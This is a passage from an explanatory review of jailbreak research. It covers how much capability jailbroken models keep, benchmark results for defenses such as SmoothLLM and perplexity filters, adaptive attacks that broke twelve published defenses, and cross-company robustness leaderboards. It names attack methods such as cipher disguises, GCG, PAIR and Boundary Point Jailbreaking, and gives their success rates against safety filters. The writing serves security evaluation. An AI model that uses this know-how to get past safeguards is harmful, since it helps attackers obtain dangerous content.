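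Attackers can also choose their jailbreak. A high tax on PAIR offers little protection if many-shot jailbreaking works on the same request and has almost no tax. Worst-case security therefore depends on the lowest tax among the attacks that succeed. Nikolić and colleagues wanted to measure the tax on genuinely harmful tasks, so they asked leading developers to give researchers access to versions of their models without safety training.

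### Newer models lose less

Gleave contrasts the 92% figure with later work by Daniel Zhu and others at Anthropic, who he says found "basically no jailbreak tax" in some recent models. He thinks the most likely explanation is that sufficiently capable models can overcome much of the tax.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, and 19 disguise text with a cipher. The researchers used harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

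On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it used its maximum thinking effort. These are the scores before and after jailbreaking, averaged over all the jailbreaks:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 92.4% → 87.3% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 89.9% → 87.8% |
| VCT (virology, text questions) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 71.9% → 67.4% |
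| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 97.0% → 73.2% |

Most of Opus 4.6's remaining jailbreak tax comes from the CloningScenarios benchmark, without which the average loss would be about 3.5%. At its ordinary setting, Opus 4.6 lost about 11%, almost the same as Opus 4.5, so extra thinking seems to account for much of the improvement between the two models.

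Comparing 92% with 7.7% exaggerates the change, because the first number is the worst result for any attack and the second is an average over many attacks. The 28 jailbreaks also exclude PAIR and TAP, which had some of the highest taxes in the earlier study. But Zhu and colleagues used the same set of jailbreaks on weak and strong models, so their finding that stronger Claude models lose less doesn't depend on the earlier figures.

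Their partial explanation is that Opus 4.5 could decode some ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that a model was much more likely to answer correctly when it had decoded the question. This may also help reconcile the two papers, because a better model can read a difficult cipher but can't recover details that an attack such as PAIR has dropped from the question.

Jailbreaks generally lowered scores more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP, though five benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent on longer biology tasks, and nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40% on average. The agents often lapsed into plain text that a monitor would have flagged, so the figure doesn't show what a skilled attacker could achieve.

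The worst case is more troubling than the average. An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2% at maximum thinking. Across the three Claude models with Anthropic's protective filters, it got past the filter on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts. Most of the other 27 jailbreaks rarely got through, so the larger performance losses they cause matter less in practice.

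Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend that developers not count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable when they make a safety case, an argument that the model is safe enough to deploy. That advice seems right even though they studied only one company's models, since a single effective attack that leaves the model's capabilities mostly intact is enough to defeat such an argument. They also assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Developers can best check this because they have the versions without safety training that Nikolić and colleagues asked for.

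## How should a defense be tested before it is believed?

A defense's score can depend heavily on which attack the tester picks. For JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues took the prompts that four attacks had produced for the undefended Vicuna model, added a defense, and sent the same prompts again. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack on Vicuna | No defense | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check |
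|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| PAIR | 69% | 55% | 69% | 0% |
| AIM template | 90% | 73% | 90% | 1% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 68% | 88% | 24% |

SmoothLLM makes ten copies of each prompt, randomly changes 10% of the characters in each copy, and uses the majority result. It cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 4%, so a paper that tested only GCG could have reported that the defense stops 95% of successful jailbreaks. But the random-search attack's success rate fell only from 89% to 68%, probably because GCG adds a string of near-gibberish that stops working if a few characters change, while a template in ordinary English still makes sense with some typos. The perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model rates as very improbable, nearly eliminated GCG's successes but did almost nothing against the other three attacks.

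All of these are transfer attacks, because the prompts came from attacks on a model with no defense. Write ASR(D, a) for the success rate of attack a against the defended system D. Then

worst-case rate of D = max over all permitted attacks a of ASR(D, a) ≥ ASR(D, a₀),

where a₀ is any single attack, including an old one that somebody has reused. The best reused attack on SmoothLLM succeeded 73% of the time, so the worst-case rate is at least 73%, and the 4% for GCG tells us nothing more about it. For Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, the same reasoning gives at least 24%. That doesn't make it the better defense, because nobody in this test tried to get around it, and its true worst-case rate could be anywhere from 24% to 100%. Chao and colleagues acknowledged this, and called their approach "possibly the simplest type of evaluation".

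A defense that refuses every request would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%, so JailbreakBench flags any defense that refuses more than 90% of its benign requests. This limit is lenient. Even without a defense, Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the benign requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna, so some of Llama-2's apparent robustness may just be a tendency to refuse.

### Twelve more defenses

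Many researchers kept testing defenses with old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests prove very little. The paper, which appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference, had fourteen authors, including Tramèr and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The title means that a defender has to settle on a design first, and an attacker can then study it and respond. Security researchers therefore judge a defense by how well it holds up against the strongest attacker, who knows how it works and has plenty of computing power. Nobody can try every possible attack, so testers have to approximate that attacker.

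Nasr and colleagues found that researchers mostly relied on two substitutes. One was a static test set, a fixed list of attack prompts that had worked on some earlier model. Many developers had since used similar prompts to design or train their defenses. A good score may then only mean that the defense recognizes attacks like these, and a real attacker will try others.

The other substitute was a generic automated attack, such as GCG, run with fairly little compute and not adapted to the defense. This would be more reasonable for image classifiers, but on text, skilled people often outperform automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues concluded that researchers were adapting their attacks less well than those who had tested image defenses a decade earlier.

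Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses, adapting and scaling up their attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks got past all twelve defenses, with success rates above 90% for most.

Some of the twelve defenses add instructions to the prompt. Others train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs or outputs, or run a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, succeeded 2% of the time on a static test set and 96% of the time with the new attack. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, let 71% of attacks through. Attacks on MELON, which uses a hidden check, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defense and 95% of the time when the attacker knew its full design.

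Most of these defenses target prompt injections, so the paper has less direct evidence about jailbreaks. However, the two that Nasr and colleagues attacked with HarmBench's jailbreak requests did no better, with attacks succeeding 98% and 100% of the time. As in 2020, the team chose defenses to cover a range of techniques, so the results don't give a failure rate for the whole field. Nor do they rank the twelve, because the tests followed different benchmarks. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they weren't just fooling the scoring system.

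### Four lessons about testing

Nasr and colleagues' first lesson is that small, static test sets are misleading. Defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with a new attack.

Their second lesson is that automated attacks can expose a weak defense but can't prove that a defense works. Developers shouldn't make surviving a particular attack program their goal. At best, they write, a test can "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that result counts only if the testers tried as hard as they could to break it.

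The third is that human red-teaming still works. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, people succeeded in 100% of cases and automated search in 69%. The human figure combines the results of more than 500 participants in an online competition, so it can't be used to compare one person with one program. But a public chatbot also faces many attackers, and only one of them has to succeed. Automated attacks have improved since then. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated attack that Zhu and colleagues found so effective against Anthropic's filters.

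The last lesson is the familiar one that attacks can fool automated judges.

Nasr and colleagues recommend that academics try to break their own defense by hand before publishing it, since they are often in the best position to know its weak points. Academics should also release the code and make it easy for others to try attacks. Companies should tell their red-teamers how the defenses work.

Unlike the JailbreakBench paper, this one states who did what. Tramèr is one of five main contributors. He proposed the human red-teaming experiments with Sander Schulhoff and Michael Ilie, and those two organized them. Tramèr also wrote the first draft with Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini. Other members of the team developed and ran the automated attacks.

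### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Eight months earlier, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had given a more general explanation for why such tests go wrong. This position paper, which Tramèr co-wrote and which criticizes circular judges, argues that the move from image classifiers to language models made research on attacks harder in three ways.

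Jailbreak problems are harder to define because "harmful" has no definition, there is no limit on prompts, and it isn't obvious what should count as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, the output is harmful, but the user hasn't discovered anything new.

Jailbreaks are harder to defend against than attacks on image classifiers because the best image defenses relied on a clear limit to how much an attacker could change the image. Researchers could train a classifier on the strongest attacks a program could find within that limit, and sometimes they could prove that no permitted change would alter the label. Defenders of language models have no such limit or formal goal, so they mostly train on known attacks, add filters, or make random changes to the input.

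Evaluation is harder partly because of the judges and partly because developers keep changing commercial systems, often without announcing it. If an attack works in March and fails in June, outsiders can't tell whether the company trained the model differently, added a filter or blocked that specific prompt, so they can't compare one year's results with the next.

In a recent example, according to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many harmful requests. It worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had identified. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how well the final version worked. An academic group with no special access would have even less chance of confirming a fix.

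Rando and colleagues point out that after a decade of work, researchers have largely failed to solve even the small, well-defined problem of pixel changes. They worry that another decade on a vaguer problem may not produce much progress either.

Their remedy is for each paper to state which of two purposes it serves. If it demonstrates a real-world risk, it can define harm loosely, as long as the danger is clear and immediate. If it aims at scientific understanding, it should study a narrow problem with a formal definition, so that other researchers can measure progress and build on it. A narrow version of jailbreaking might only let the attacker add a prefix of fixed length or make a limited number of changes to a sentence.

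The jailbreak tax experiments come close to the scientific kind, because a math answer is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks is harmful. JailbreakBench fits less well because, although it is meant to measure progress, it allows prompts of any length and uses a language model as judge.

### Objections

Some researchers welcome the change because they think small pixel changes were only ever a stand-in for real attacks, and the field has now moved on to the threats that matter. Rando and colleagues reply that if researchers can't solve a carefully limited problem, they have little hope of solving the open-ended one. That seems right, but solving the limited problem might not help much with the open-ended one. A model might resist every possible 20-token prefix and still be jailbroken by a long story. Narrow problems are therefore more useful for ruling out bad defenses than for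 showing that a good one is safe.

Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define what a chatbot must never say, let alone check it, because an attacker can split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. They are answering the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial examples, since a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for building a bomb, while a classifier has to label every image correctly. Some newer defenses look for signs of harmful output in the model's internal activity, but similar detectors for adversarial images eventually failed against new attacks.

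Another objection is that no single safeguard has to be perfect if a company uses several. Rando and colleagues accept that layered safeguards have protected users. But they worry that the layers are complicated and often secret, which prevents outsiders from running rigorous adaptive tests, and they say this kind of secrecy has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. Nasr and colleagues report that they could still get through several filters combined, although they think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. These are good reasons not to call a layered system secure, but they don't justify removing the layers, and neither paper suggests doing so.

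Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power. This may seem unrealistic, but they say they wanted to know whether each defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. A defense can legitimately rely on the amount of computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. A defense that can be broken in a day on a cluster of GPUs doesn't meet that standard.

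Some organizations do have very large budgets. OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before the full release of GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one of Nvidia's A100 chips for about 80 years. Still, the objection is partly valid when a company is deciding whether to release a model. If the main worry is amateurs, the company needs a test that measures how much time or money an attack takes.

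### Are models getting harder to break?

In early 2025, Rando and colleagues accepted that newer models were generally harder to attack, but they thought this was mostly progress against typical attacks and that worst-case robustness had barely improved. Later tests have measured more directly how much effort an attack requires.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer biological misuse requests, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new universal jailbreak. The attackers were skilled and worked against a specific target, so the result is evidence of progress against strong attackers too.

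However, it covers only one pair of models, in one of the areas companies defend most heavily. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute put the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. More capable models did not reliably resist attacks better. In data from a public competition, scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defenses matters more.

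FAR.AI, which Adam Gleave runs, found equally large differences between companies in July 2026. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 common jailbreak techniques that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. The requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any of these five areas.

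| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attack would cost. But the gap between the models is very large, which supports using layered safeguards. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on several layers of defense.

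FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random from a collection of 100 million, and none worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If a share p of all the combinations worked, the chance of missing every one of them in 1,000 draws would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% at p = 0.3%. The test therefore makes it unlikely that more than about 0.3% of the combinations work on either model. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the collection could still contain many universal jailbreaks.

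The automated judge also missed about a third of the real jailbreaks in biology when Timm and colleagues compared it with human labels. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and not count as universal. The problem is probably smaller in practice, because complete answers should be easier to recognize, and ten combinations did pass the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The missed jailbreaks also don't explain the gap between companies, since the judge's error rates were too similar across models to change the ranking.

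The biggest limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks essential. FAR.AI says in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that a good result is "not a certificate of safety". A test with a fixed budget can expose weak models and compare models under the same attacks, but it can't rule out that someone who spends more or tries something different will succeed.

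There is already evidence that how a defense is tested matters for the models that did well. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked on either model. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted as they went. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model in its tests. In June, a month before FAR.AI tested Fable 5, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a successful attack on it.

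FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak when it tested GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had previously taken six hours to find one. OpenAI had changed the safeguards in the meantime, so it's unclear whether the fixes worked or FAR.AI's attacks were too weak to find a jailbreak that still existed.

Newer models seem to be improving further. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI had earlier found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI may have used harder attacks, and refusals by the model itself are only one layer of its defenses. OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that they no longer worked, which is a good use for a static test set. It ran new automated attacks to look for weaknesses that the old prompts would miss.
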